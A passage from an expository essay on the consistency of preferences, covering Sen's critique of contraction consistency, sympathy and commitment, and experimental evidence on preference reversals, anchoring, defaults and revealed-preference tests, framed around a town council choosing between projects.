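A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a man to tea, and he accepts. If the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have stayed at home. He therefore chooses staying at home from the longer menu but not from the shorter one, so contraction consistency fails here too. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain his behaviour by separating what he chooses from what he cares about. He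 prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 to him. If he thinks it 90 per cent likely that the house has no cocaine, tea is worth 9 to him on average, so he goes. If he is offered cocaine, he knows the house has it, so tea is worth 0 and he stays at home.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar customer in 1957. He orders fish in an unfamiliar restaurant, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that there are also snails and frog's legs. He wants steak only from a good kitchen, and he has learned that only good restaurants serve frog's legs. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that he differs from the guest with the apple. The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which the menu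 helps him guess but doesn't determine. The guest cares about whether an apple is the last one, which nobody can state without mentioning what else is in the basket.

Baccelli thinks the tea example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the order of events. Once the man knows about the cocaine, he will probably refuse a plain invitation to tea as well. If he saw both menus at the start, or could revise his earlier choice, the inconsistency would disappear. This is right if one man receives both invitations from the same host. But consistency conditions also cover what he would do if he only ever received one of them, and then he would have no earlier choice to revise. Baccelli concedes in a note that one could treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation.

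### Consistent with what?

Suppose the polite guest has a twin who has the same beliefs and makes the same choices, but doesn't care about manners. She just wants an apple, yet she leaves the last one. Her choices make no sense, although her sister's identical choices do. Baccelli uses twins like these to support Sen's view that whether choices are consistent depends on the aims, values or norms behind them.

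Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, accepted that economists still have pragmatic reasons to use the conditions of internal consistency.

His view of consistency matters for Arrow's theorem, which requires the town's collective ranking to be an ordering. If consistency is not a fair demand on a polite guest, it may not be a fair demand on a town either, and giving it up might remove the impossibility. Sen proved that it does not. As Sakamoto and Tadenuma (2024), in *Independent Decisiveness, Dictatorship, and Inter-menu Consistency*, set out his result, it applies to any menu of three or more options and to any rule that meets three conditions:

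1. The rule always chooses something.
2. It never chooses an option if everybody prefers some other option on the menu.
3. Suppose that a group prefers the park to housing and that, however the other residents rank these two, some set of opinions about the remaining options would lead the rule to choose the park and reject housing. Then the rule must reject housing whenever the group prefers the park to it, whatever anybody thinks of the remaining options.

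For any such menu, one resident is then a dictator, meaning that the rule never chooses an option if she prefers another on the menu. None of the conditions compares choices from different menus, so the problem does not come from requiring the town to choose consistently across menus.

The argument depends heavily on the third condition. Suppose each resident gives two points to her favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Two residents rank the park first, then housing, then the market, and a third ranks housing first, then the market, then the park. The park and housing tie for first with four points each. If the two residents had put housing below the market, the park would have won, even though nobody would have changed how they ranked the park against housing. This points system therefore fails the third condition, but a town may accept that if it thinks opinions about the market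 are relevant to the choice between the park and housing.

Sakamoto and Tadenuma also point out that Sen's dictator may rule over only one menu. One resident could decide about public health and another about transport, which may be sensible if each is the best expert available. To prove that a single resident dictates over every menu of three or more options, we need a further condition that links the town's choices across menus. Sen dropped the consistency requirement only for the town. His theorem, like Arrow's, still assumes that every resident has an ordering, so it does not cover Omar.

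### Calling it "the last apple"

The obvious reply to Sen is that he has described the options badly. The guest never chose between an apple and nothing. She chose between taking the last apple and taking nothing, and on the other occasion between taking an apple while leaving one and taking nothing. She can rank these options quite normally:

1. taking an apple and leaving one;
2. taking nothing;
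3. taking the last apple.

This ordering explains both choices, and they no longer violate contraction consistency, because the option she took from the full basket is not on the other menu.

Sen could accept much of this. Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that Sen distinguished a "culmination outcome", such as having an apple, from a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how the person came to have it. But Sen thought that conditions linking different menus would be of little use if an option's identity changed with every menu.

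Bhattacharyya and colleagues show the extreme form of this problem, in which every option's description includes the whole menu. One option is then "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears" and another is "an apple from a tray with two apples and ten pears". No option appears on more than one menu, so no choices can conflict. Someone who picks fruit by rolling dice would pass every test. He would technically have an ordering, but it would be useless for predicting what he will take from the next tray or for deciding what to give him.

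So redescription needs some limit. In *When x Becomes x′*, Hudík notes that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same from one menu to another, and have relied on intuition and modelling skill.

Bossert and Suzumura avoid the problem by keeping the descriptions of the options unchanged and removing the options that a norm forbids. When there is one apple, taking it would be impolite, so the guest can only take nothing. When there are two, she can take either. Ranking apples above nothing then explains what she does. Her choices can still be tested for consistency, because an apple counts as the same option on every tray. If she took pears over apples from one tray with plenty of both, and apples over pears from another, her choices would conflict.

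The method assumes that she never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find this implausible in general. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, even though he would politely leave the last pear. Another difficulty is that Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restrictions on what a norm can forbid, so an observer could always claim that some norm forbade everything she didn't take. Any choices would then fit an ordering in which she is indifferent between everything. To rule this out, the observer needs evidence of the norm besides the choices themselves.

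### Which differences count?

Baccelli defends redescription more carefully, by asking what each of Sen's characters is really choosing. One of them fasts when he could eat well, but eats a little when there is only a little food. Fasting is pointless for him unless he could have had a proper meal. Baccelli suggests that this man cares about which menu he faces, and that he would choose a menu with plenty of food over one with little, which breaks no consistency condition. The guest who likes cake always takes the second-largest slice, which is consistent once the slices are labelled by rank.

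The apple case is trickier. If the host has already had some fruit, taking the last apple isn't rude. The guest may then take it one time and leave it another, although the menu was "apple or nothing" both times. Under that description, there isn't even a fact about what she chooses from the menu. Baccelli takes this as a sign that the description was wrong.

He concludes that Sen was too quick to say that every condition on choice has exceptions. There always seems to be some description of a coherent person's options under which she satisfies contraction consistency but could have violated it. But to find that description, an observer must already know something about what she prefers. If this is right, Sen's main claim was too modest, because a person's preferences help to determine even what her options are, before anyone asks whether she chooses consistently between them.

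In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two descriptions pick out different options only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. These preferences form a cycle. Maurice could break it by treating staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and staying at home when he could have gone climbing as different options, but Broome allows this only if it is rational to care about the difference.

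Maurice has a fair case, because people can reasonably mind turning down a challenge. Omar doesn't, because although he has a reason for each of his preferences, he has none for thinking that housing is a different thing when the alternative is a park.

Broome's limit works, but it requires somebody to judge which differences are worth caring about. An economist who thinks table manners are silly will have to call the guest irrational. The guest might also care about a difference that everybody else finds pointless, and on Broome's view her caring would not be enough to make it count. An economist who hoped to avoid value judgments by looking only at behaviour would have to make one before saying whether the behaviour was consistent.

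Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to model the reasons directly. In *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016), they treat each option as having properties, some of which may depend on the menu. Certain properties motivate the person in a given context, and she compares options by a fixed weighing of the motivating properties that each one has. For the guest, two properties are enough:

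| Option | Gives her fruit | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the last apple | Yes | No |
| Taking an apple and leaving one | Yes | Yes |
| Taking nothing | No | Yes |

If she ranks fruit with politeness first, politeness alone second and fruit alone third, she behaves as Sen described. The model also predicts that she will leave the last pear if she likes pears about as much as apples, whereas a description of the whole menu yields no predictions.

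Dietrich and List distinguish the guest's case from another effect of context. The guest's choices are menu-dependent but have a good explanation, since the guest cares about the same two properties whether there is one apple or two. A shopper who picks the cheap wine when the label mentions price, and the French wine when it mentions France, is responding to different properties each time. Such choices are context-dependent, as choices in experiments often are, and it is harder to say which of them a rule should respect. The model also needs limits, because an observer who may invent a new motive for every awkward choice can again explain anything.

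Tactical voting can break contraction consistency even when a person's preferences stay the same. Ruth ranks the park over housing and housing over the market, but she votes for housing only to keep the market out. If the council took the market off the ballot, she would vote for the park. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, explain that game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what other people do, doesn't require consistent choices between strategies, because people care about outcomes and no single player's strategy fixes the outcome. They also argue that an outsider can never validly conclude from observed behaviour that a person satisfies or breaks the conditions, even in the simplest choices under certainty.

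### Paying for the lane

Even if the observer finds that Tom's choices fit a single ordering, that ordering may not rank the options by how well off they would make him. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) attacked the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do. He was mainly concerned with whether people really behave that way, and didn't think it mattered much whether economists called such behaviour rational.

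Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. If knowing that somebody is being tortured makes you miserable, you feel sympathy, and you will be better off if the torture stops. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you have a commitment. A person acting on a commitment may knowingly choose something that is worse for her than another available option.

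For example, Tom and Pia share a lane that needs repair, and each can buy a load of gravel. Buying a load lowers the buyer's welfare by 3 units, and the gravel raises each person's welfare by 2. The last column of the table shows what happens if Tom feels sympathy for Pia, so that his welfare also rises or falls by 0.8 times whatever she gains or loses.

| Who pays | Pia's welfare | Tom's welfare | Tom's welfare with sympathy |
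|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Only Pia | −1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Tom | 2 | −1 | 0.6 |

Without sympathy, Tom is better off not paying, whatever Pia does. He gets 2 instead of 1 if she pays, and 0 instead of −1 if she doesn't. Pia is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if they both look after themselves, neither pays and both get 0, when they could have had 1 each by paying.

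Now suppose they both pay, because each thinks it wrong to leave a neighbour with the bill. Their welfare rankings are as selfish as before. Tom knows he would be better off if Pia paid alone, but he pays anyway. An economist who equates what Tom chooses with what is best for him will wrongly conclude that Tom is better off when both pay than when only Pia does. Sen had already made this point with the prisoner's dilemma in his 1973 paper. Two people who act as if they were less selfish than they are can both do better by their own selfish standards.

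If Tom feels sympathy instead, he has no dilemma, because paying is better for him whatever Pia does. He gets 1.8 instead of 1.2 if she pays, and 0.6 instead of 0 if she doesn't. He buys the gravel whether he acts from sympathy or commitment, so nobody can tell his motive from the purchase. But his motive matters if the council considers excusing him from paying while Pia still has to. Excusing him would raise his welfare by 1 unit if he acts from commitment and lower it by 0.6 if he acts from sympathy.

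Sen gives the example of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. Sen thought the first boy's anger pointed to commitment, because someone who would have taken the small apple out of sympathy would have lost nothing. Peacock, in *Introduction*, finds that the example leaves much unclear, and the anger has other explanations. For instance, the first boy may have expected the second to return his good manners.

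Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, also finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, one that is only a feeling and one that moves people to act. The first kind is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer welfare from choices. A person may be deeply upset by a distant famine and do nothing, so her welfare falls but her choices don't change. Still, sympathy fits fairly easily into orthodox theory, and Peacock thinks this is why Sen was more interested in commitment.

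Osmani explains why by separating three assumptions that economists often make together:

- a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and the rest of her own life;
- her only goal is her own welfare;
- she chooses only to advance her own goals.

Sympathy contradicts the first assumption but can be consistent with the other two. Economists such as Gary Becker have therefore been able to add altruism to their models while still assuming that everybody maximises her own welfare. Commitment conflicts with that idea, and Sen was particularly critical of the third assumption.

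An economist might reply that Tom pays to avoid feeling guilty. If guilt would take away 1.5 units, letting Pia pay alone would leave him with only 0.5, and paying would be in his interest. Some people probably do pay for this reason. But suppose Tom could take a pill that removed all guilt. If he only wanted to avoid the feeling, he should take the pill and let Pia pay. If he thinks it would be wrong to leave her with the bill, the pill doesn't help, because leaving her with it would still be wrong. Osmani similarly says that people may value keeping a commitment beyond any satisfaction it gives them. An economist who insists that every commitment must hide some feeling rescues the theory in the same way as one who includes the whole menu in the description of an apple.

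### Rankings of rankings

Sen thought that economists expected too much of a single ordering. They used it to represent what a person does, what is good for her and what she thinks she ought to do. He suggested that we also need a meta-ranking, which ranks possible rankings of the options. Tom could have any of these attitudes to the lane:

- He would rather not pay, whatever Pia does.
- He would rather pay if Pia pays, but not otherwise.
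- He would rather pay, whatever Pia does.

Tom may admire the last attitude most and the first least, even if the first matches his own welfare. His meta-ranking then includes a moral view that his welfare ranking leaves out. A meta-ranking can also show a conflict within a person, as when a smoker wants a cigarette more than anything else on offer but wishes she didn't.

Osmani goes further and says that it is much more rational to maximise according to a meta-ranking than according to whatever preferences one happens to have. This doesn't settle what a council should do, because a meta-ranking may have gaps, as Sen allowed ordinary rankings to have, and may come from the circumstances that the council is trying to judge. The slave who trained himself not to want freedom would rank his contented preferences above his old ones, but that would not help to justify his enslavement. The council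 can learn something about Tom from his meta-ranking that it can't learn from his choices, but it still has to decide whether to give him what would make him better off, what he would choose, or what he wishes he would choose.

### Everything considered

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists should deal with commitment more simply, by using "preference" to mean a ranking that takes into account everything a person considers relevant, including her duties. On this definition, Tom prefers paying to letting Pia pay alone, and his commitment helps form that preference rather than competing with it.

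Hausman agrees with Sen that a choice does not reveal a preference by itself, because the choice also depends on what the person believes. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her.

Hausman's definition works well for explaining behaviour because it needs only one ranking for each person and allows for every motive that Sen described. A passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes choice as a possible compromise between various considerations, of which personal welfare "may be just one". Hausman could agree, and he would call the result of the compromise a preference.

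But then we can't assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer, as Hausman accepts. In his view, people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them only when those people are concerned with their own interests and know enough to judge them. He and Sen disagree about how best to use the word "preference", and perhaps about how much a single ranking can usefully represent, but they agree that people can make choices that leave them worse off. Under either definition, Tom's choice leaves him 1 unit worse off than if he had let Pia pay alone.

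Cost-benefit analysis treats what people would pay as a measure of what they gain, which is a serious problem when they would pay out of a sense of duty. Suppose a resident without children would pay £20 a year for a park she never intends to visit, because she thinks the town owes its children somewhere to play. If the council adds her £20 to what the parents would pay on their children's behalf, it may count the children's benefit twice, but if the council leaves it out, it ignores something she sincerely wants. Majority voting avoids this problem, since she has one vote whatever her reason for wanting the park.

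## How inconsistent are preferences when they are tested?

In a vote, that resident chooses between the park and something else, while in a cost-benefit study she names a sum. If she has one ordering, both methods should at least give the same answer about which project she ranks higher. The American psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people make choices and set prices in different ways. They tested this with bets, because an experimenter can state a bet's terms exactly.

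### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that offered a good chance of a modest win with long shots at a bigger one. Here is one of their pairs, counting each hundred of the experiment's points as a dollar:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Expected value |
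|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

A bet's expected value is its average result over many plays. For the safer bet this is (35 × 4 − 1 × 1)/36, and for the long shot (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50)/36, so the two differ by little more than a cent.

One student chose the safer bet all three times he saw this pair. He also named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet if he owned it. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of their interview with him, he asked $5, $6.50 and $5.50 for the long shot, but only $4 each time for the safer bet. He put a higher price on the bet he kept turning down. Even $4 was too much, since the safer bet could never pay more than $4 and might cost him a dollar.

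Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic looked for it in three experiments:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs of bets analysed | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Bets played for money | No | No | Yes |
| After choosing the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 83% | 51% | 56% |
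| After choosing the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 6% | 27% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet. They also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they reversed as when they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals well.

The third experiment had only fourteen participants but was carefully run. The experimenter saw each participant alone, asked every question three times and reminded him of his earlier answers before the last round. A roulette wheel then produced an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the participant's price, he sold the bet at the offered amount, and otherwise he played it. This rule gave participants a reason to be honest, because somebody who asks $6 for a bet that is worth $4 to him may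 have to turn down $5. Six participants still reversed their preferences every time they could, and another five sometimes did.

Perhaps people have one preference and merely make slips. Suppose that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *a* be the proportion of cases in which people choose the safer bet and price it higher, *b* the proportion in which they choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, *c* the proportion with the opposite reversal, and *d* the proportion in which the long shot comes first both times. Then

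*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

In the first experiment *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never be more than 0.25, so no value of *p* fits. The other two experiments also gave results above 0.25, so slips of this simple kind can't account for the reversals.

The second experiment gives a better clue to why choices and prices differ. People chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the bigger possible loss, but only 34 per cent of the time when it carried the smaller one. The losses made no such difference to prices. The difference in possible winnings affected prices but not choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic inferred that people naming a price start from the amount to win and then don't reduce it enough for the risk of losing. A choice between two bets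 offers no similar starting point. One participant said that his valuation of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Afterwards the experimenter interviewed eleven of the participants in the third experiment and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when she described a money pump. In a money pump based on the student's final prices, he would buy the long shot for $5.50, swap it for the safer bet, which he likes better, and sell that for $4, leaving him $1.50 poorer and without a bet. The other two participants refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they felt.

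Economists did not welcome these results. Grether and Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected the effect to disappear, or at least shrink a great deal, with stronger incentives and stricter controls. It did neither, and many others have since reproduced it. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets on which they could expect to lose. According to *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, an eye-tracking study from 2021, reversals often occur in more than half of the cases in which people choose the safer bet.

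### Prices without cycles

Grether and Plott wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that no principle of optimisation lies behind even the simplest human choices.

The student's choices may have been transitive, although he looks as confused as Omar. He chose the safer bet over the long shot, but his prices imply that he prefers the long shot to $4.50, and $4.50 to the safer bet. These three preferences form a circle, but two of them are inferred from his prices. Nobody had offered him a choice between $4.50 and either bet.

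In the main experiment of *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), Loomes and Pogrebna asked 184 people at the University of Warwick to choose between a 25 per cent chance of £50 and an 80 per cent chance of £12, and also between each bet and various sums of money. They asked every question several times, mixed in with others, because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. How often someone takes a bet rather than the money shows roughly what the bet is worth to her. In an earlier experiment, which offered each of nine sums from £4 to £12 four times, a person who took the bet 18 times out of 36 valued it at about £8.

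The same 184 people also stated the value of each bet directly by moving a slider. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided mentioning buying, selling or prices, to make the task as much like choosing as possible.

| | Value inferred from choices | Value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average for the safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who chose the safer bet but valued the long shot more | 12 | 117 |
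| People who did the opposite | 1 | 1 |

Most people's preferences reversed when they stated the values themselves, but reversals nearly disappeared when the values were derived from choices. Eighty-five people, almost half of the sample, stated a value above £12 for the long shot, more than the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet on all eight occasions.

This is strong evidence that most reversals don't come from cyclic preferences. An earlier study by Tversky and colleagues similarly attributed perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the effect to cycles. A few of the 12 people who still reversed may have had cyclic preferences, since 12 against 1 is too lopsided to be luck.

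Cycles in actual choices also need careful handling. Suppose that two bets are worth exactly the same to somebody, but her choices vary, and vary more when the long shot is involved. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example in which she faces a sum of money somewhat above that common value. She takes the long shot over the money 27 per cent of the time, the money over the safer bet 93 per cent of the time, and the safer bet over the long shot half of the time. The chance that she does all three is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13 per cent. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent. An experimenter who tested a hundred people like her would find far more cycles in one direction than in the other, and might wrongly conclude that their underlying preferences run in a circle. (Tversky had reported cycles among gambles that he designed to produce them, and later analysts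 have argued about those too.)

Variability in people's choices helps explain why preference reversals happen. Wagner, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, in *Preference Reversals*, timed people's choices and found that those involved in reversals took significantly longer. In their view, people evaluate the bets imprecisely, which produces some reversals in both directions, and tend to overprice long shots, which makes one direction much more common.

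The prices people put on bets can be consistent with each other even when they don't match the same people's choices. Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to value two different long shots, and those who put a high value on one nearly always put a high value on the other (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But the correlation between the stated value of a long shot and the value inferred from choices involving the same bet was only 0.17. Someone who studied only these people's valuations, or only their choices, would therefore find a good deal of regularity and might never suspect that the two disagree.

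Preference reversal is therefore mainly evidence of context dependence. People rank the same bets differently depending on whether they choose between them or value them. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that if this also happens with environmental goods, cost-benefit analysis based on stated values may give priority to projects that citizens would not choose. They decline to say that either method reveals people's true preferences, so their work does not entitle a council that prefers votes to dismiss the stated values as mistakes.

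### Arbitrary numbers and ticked boxes

What people will pay can also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the goods. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) report six experiments on such "anchors" in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. In the best known, American business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

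Yet nearly all the students offered more for a good bottle of wine than for an ordinary one. Their valuations were consistent with each other, though an arbitrary number had helped to set their level. Ariely and colleagues concluded that such valuations "can easily create an illusion of order". The arbitrary level may not matter much for a vote, which uses only the ranking, but it would matter a lot for cost-benefit analysis.

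Anchoring has not held up equally well in every experiment. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated an experiment in which Ariely and colleagues had paid people to listen to unpleasant sounds, and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Anchors probably do influence some valuations, but it isn't safe to assume that a random number will more than triple what people offer for a keyboard. The evidence for preference reversal is much stronger.

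A default is an option that takes effect unless the person picks another. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested defaults on an important decision in *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013). They asked 132 seriously ill patients to complete an advance directive, a form that records for doctors what care a person wants if she can no longer speak for herself. Patients could choose care aimed at comfort or treatment to prolong life, which could mean a ventilator or a feeding tube. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to three versions of the form.

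Among patients whose form already had comfort care ticked, 77 per cent ended up with comfort care, compared with 43 per cent of those whose form had life extension ticked and more than 60 per cent of those whose form had neither box ticked.

If a default only ever draws people towards the ticked box, these figures imply that about 43 per cent of the patients would have chosen comfort care on any of the forms, about 23 per cent on none of them, and the remaining 34 per cent on some forms but not others. The experiment was small, so these shares are uncertain. But on this estimate, most patients had a preference strong enough that a default against it would not have changed their choice.

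The researchers then explained that they had assigned the defaults at random, and offered everybody the chance to change their answers. Only two people did. Patients could reasonably have taken the ticked box for their doctors' advice at first, but the explanation removed that reason for keeping it. The study doesn't show why almost everyone still did. Some patients may have had no settled view, in which case neither answer was more theirs than the other. Others may have come to accept the option once they had thought of it as their own, or may have been unwilling to reopen a painful subject.

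The patients' agreement after the explanation doesn't show that they would have chosen the same care on another form. A contractarian faces the same problem if citizens accept the default voting rule in a draft constitution but would have accepted the alternative just as readily.

### Tests with budgets

Each of these experiments looks for a particular kind of inconsistency, often with options chosen to reveal it. Economists can also test how closely a person's choices fit any ordering at all, by giving her many different budgets and seeing what she buys.

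The weak axiom compares choices two at a time, while the generalised axiom of revealed preference also applies to chains of choices. Suppose Ruth buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, and buys the second when she could have afforded a third. Her purchases reveal the first basket to be at least as good as the third. She breaks the generalised axiom if she ever buys the third when the first would have cost her less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some ordering in which more is better could have produced them all.

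Few people pass perfectly, so economists measure how badly they fail. Imagine that Tom has 100 tokens to spend on points in two accounts, and that a coin toss then decides which account pays out. In the second round the prices change places:

| | Price of a left point | Price of a right point | Tom buys | Cost | Cost of his purchase in the other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 20 left, 40 right | 100 | 80 |
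| Round 2 | 2 tokens | 1 token | 40 left, 20 right | 100 | 80 |

In each round, Tom could have bought what he chose in the other round and had 20 tokens left. No ordering in which more is better allows both choices. If we cut each budget to 80 tokens, the other round's purchase would use up the whole budget, so his choices would no longer conflict in this way. His efficiency index is therefore 0.80, while a perfectly consistent person would score 1. With a fair coin, his two purchases are the same gamble, so the lost 20 per cent here means that he paid 100 tokens for something he could have had for 80.

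Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 decisions of this kind to nearly 1,200 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Such a panel is a better guide to a population of voters than a class of students. The average score was about 0.88, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the violations. Simulated people who chose at random scored much lower. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after allowing for differences in income and education.

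On this evidence, the complaint that people's preferences are simply inconsistent looks exaggerated. Most participants were not like Omar, though most still did not exactly meet Harsanyi's "weak" requirement of a complete and consistent ordering. How much a 12 per cent shortfall matters depends on what the preferences are used for. It would be acceptable for roughly predicting what people will buy, but Arrow's theorem strictly requires perfect orderings.

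But a person can score high and still behave strangely. Someone who put everything into the left account, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1, because she acts as if she cared only about left points. In rounds when left points cost more, she would pay more for a gamble she could have bought for less through the right account. The test also presents every budget in the same way, so it can't detect a person whose ranking would change with the presentation. If an arbitrary anchor raised all of someone's valuations together, her choices in a single session might still look consistent.

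One person's score is also not very dependable. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found low reliability in such measurements of rationality, and found it again in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. A resident who scores badly today may do well next month. This barely weakens the finding that people are fairly consistent on average, since chance variations in individual scores tend to cancel out over a large sample. But it is a good reason not to use one session to decide whose preferences deserve to count.

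### Learning what one wants

Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit the psychologists, later proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis". It holds that people in an unfamiliar situation may act impulsively or inconsistently at first, but that practice, feedback and real incentives gradually bring their choices into line with what they want. If so, experiments that ask a novice one question about an odd gamble exaggerate how inconsistent people's preferences are.

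The economist John List tested this idea at a sports-card show in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). He gave each participant one of two similar collectibles at random, then offered to swap it for the other. If the starting object made no difference, about half of the participants should have accepted. Professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what they had been given, although the frequent traders among them behaved much like the dealers. In a later experiment, List assigned trading experience at random and it still weakened people's attachment to what they had been given, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because less attached people become dealers.

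Experience has also reduced preference reversals, though less completely. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effect of incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets. According to Collins and James (2015), reversals became less frequent in these experiments. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets being played before they decided. Those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price for it, on average, than for the long shot. The usual reversals became rarer but still outnumbered the opposite kind.

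Ariely and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that experience with a good doesn't weaken the effect of an anchor, and that markets don't necessarily do so either. Their finding need not contradict List's. A listener who has heard an unpleasant sound ten times knows exactly how unpleasant it is, but she still doesn't know how many cents she should accept for hearing it again. But a dealer who keeps a card for no good reason can see that he has lost a sale.

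*Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) reports repeated auctions in which bids tended to move towards the previous round's price, whatever that price was. Bidders may therefore come to agree with each other and with their own earlier bids without discovering what they want. If the market supplies their valuations, the objection changes from context dependence to endogeneity, because the council would be justifying the market by prices that the market itself had taught people to accept.

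More recent evidence points to the same mixture of order and dependence on method. A 2025 meta-analysis by Wu, Vieider and colleagues combined 812 estimates from 166 papers on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. It confirms some broad regularities. For example, people on average become less sensitive to further changes as the amounts grow. But the estimates also vary systematically with the procedure researchers used, and much of the variation between studies remains unexplained. If a council took a figure for its residents' attitude to risk from one of these papers, that figure would partly reflect how the researchers measured it.

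How consistent people's preferences appear depends on how they are tested. Loomes and Pogrebna showed their participants the two bets side by side eight times, and 144 of the 184 made the same choice every time. When the same people stated a value for each bet on four occasions, only 16 gave identical values every time for both bets. A value in steps of ten pence has more room to vary than a choice between two options, but the differences were often large. The typical participant's four values had a standard deviation of nearly £3 for the long shot and about 60 pence for the safer bet.

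So the council will probably get more consistent answers if it asks residents to choose between two fully described plans than if it asks what a park is worth in pounds. But residents have less information than Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, who could see every possible outcome and its probability. Residents know which of two bus routes they prefer because they take one every morning and notice when it is late, but few have watched an empty site become a park, and they may vote on this one only once.

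## Can preferences be well ordered if they cannot be fully stated or measured?

A defender of preferences can accept all these experiments and still insist that Ruth's preferences are well ordered. On this view, her inconsistent answers are like readings from a faulty bathroom scale, which are poor evidence of a person's weight but don't show that the person has no weight.

The reply distinguishes having an ordering from being able to state it or measure it. Ruth has an ordering if her comparisons of the options fit into one complete and transitive ranking, whether or not anybody asks her about them. She can state it if she can report that ranking. Somebody can measure it if they can find out how much more she wants the park than housing, or whether she wants the park more than Tom does. Having an ordering doesn't obviously require either of the other two. But while nobody doubts that people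 have weights, it is disputed whether they have orderings, and the comparison with a scale assumes that they do.

### A thousand packages

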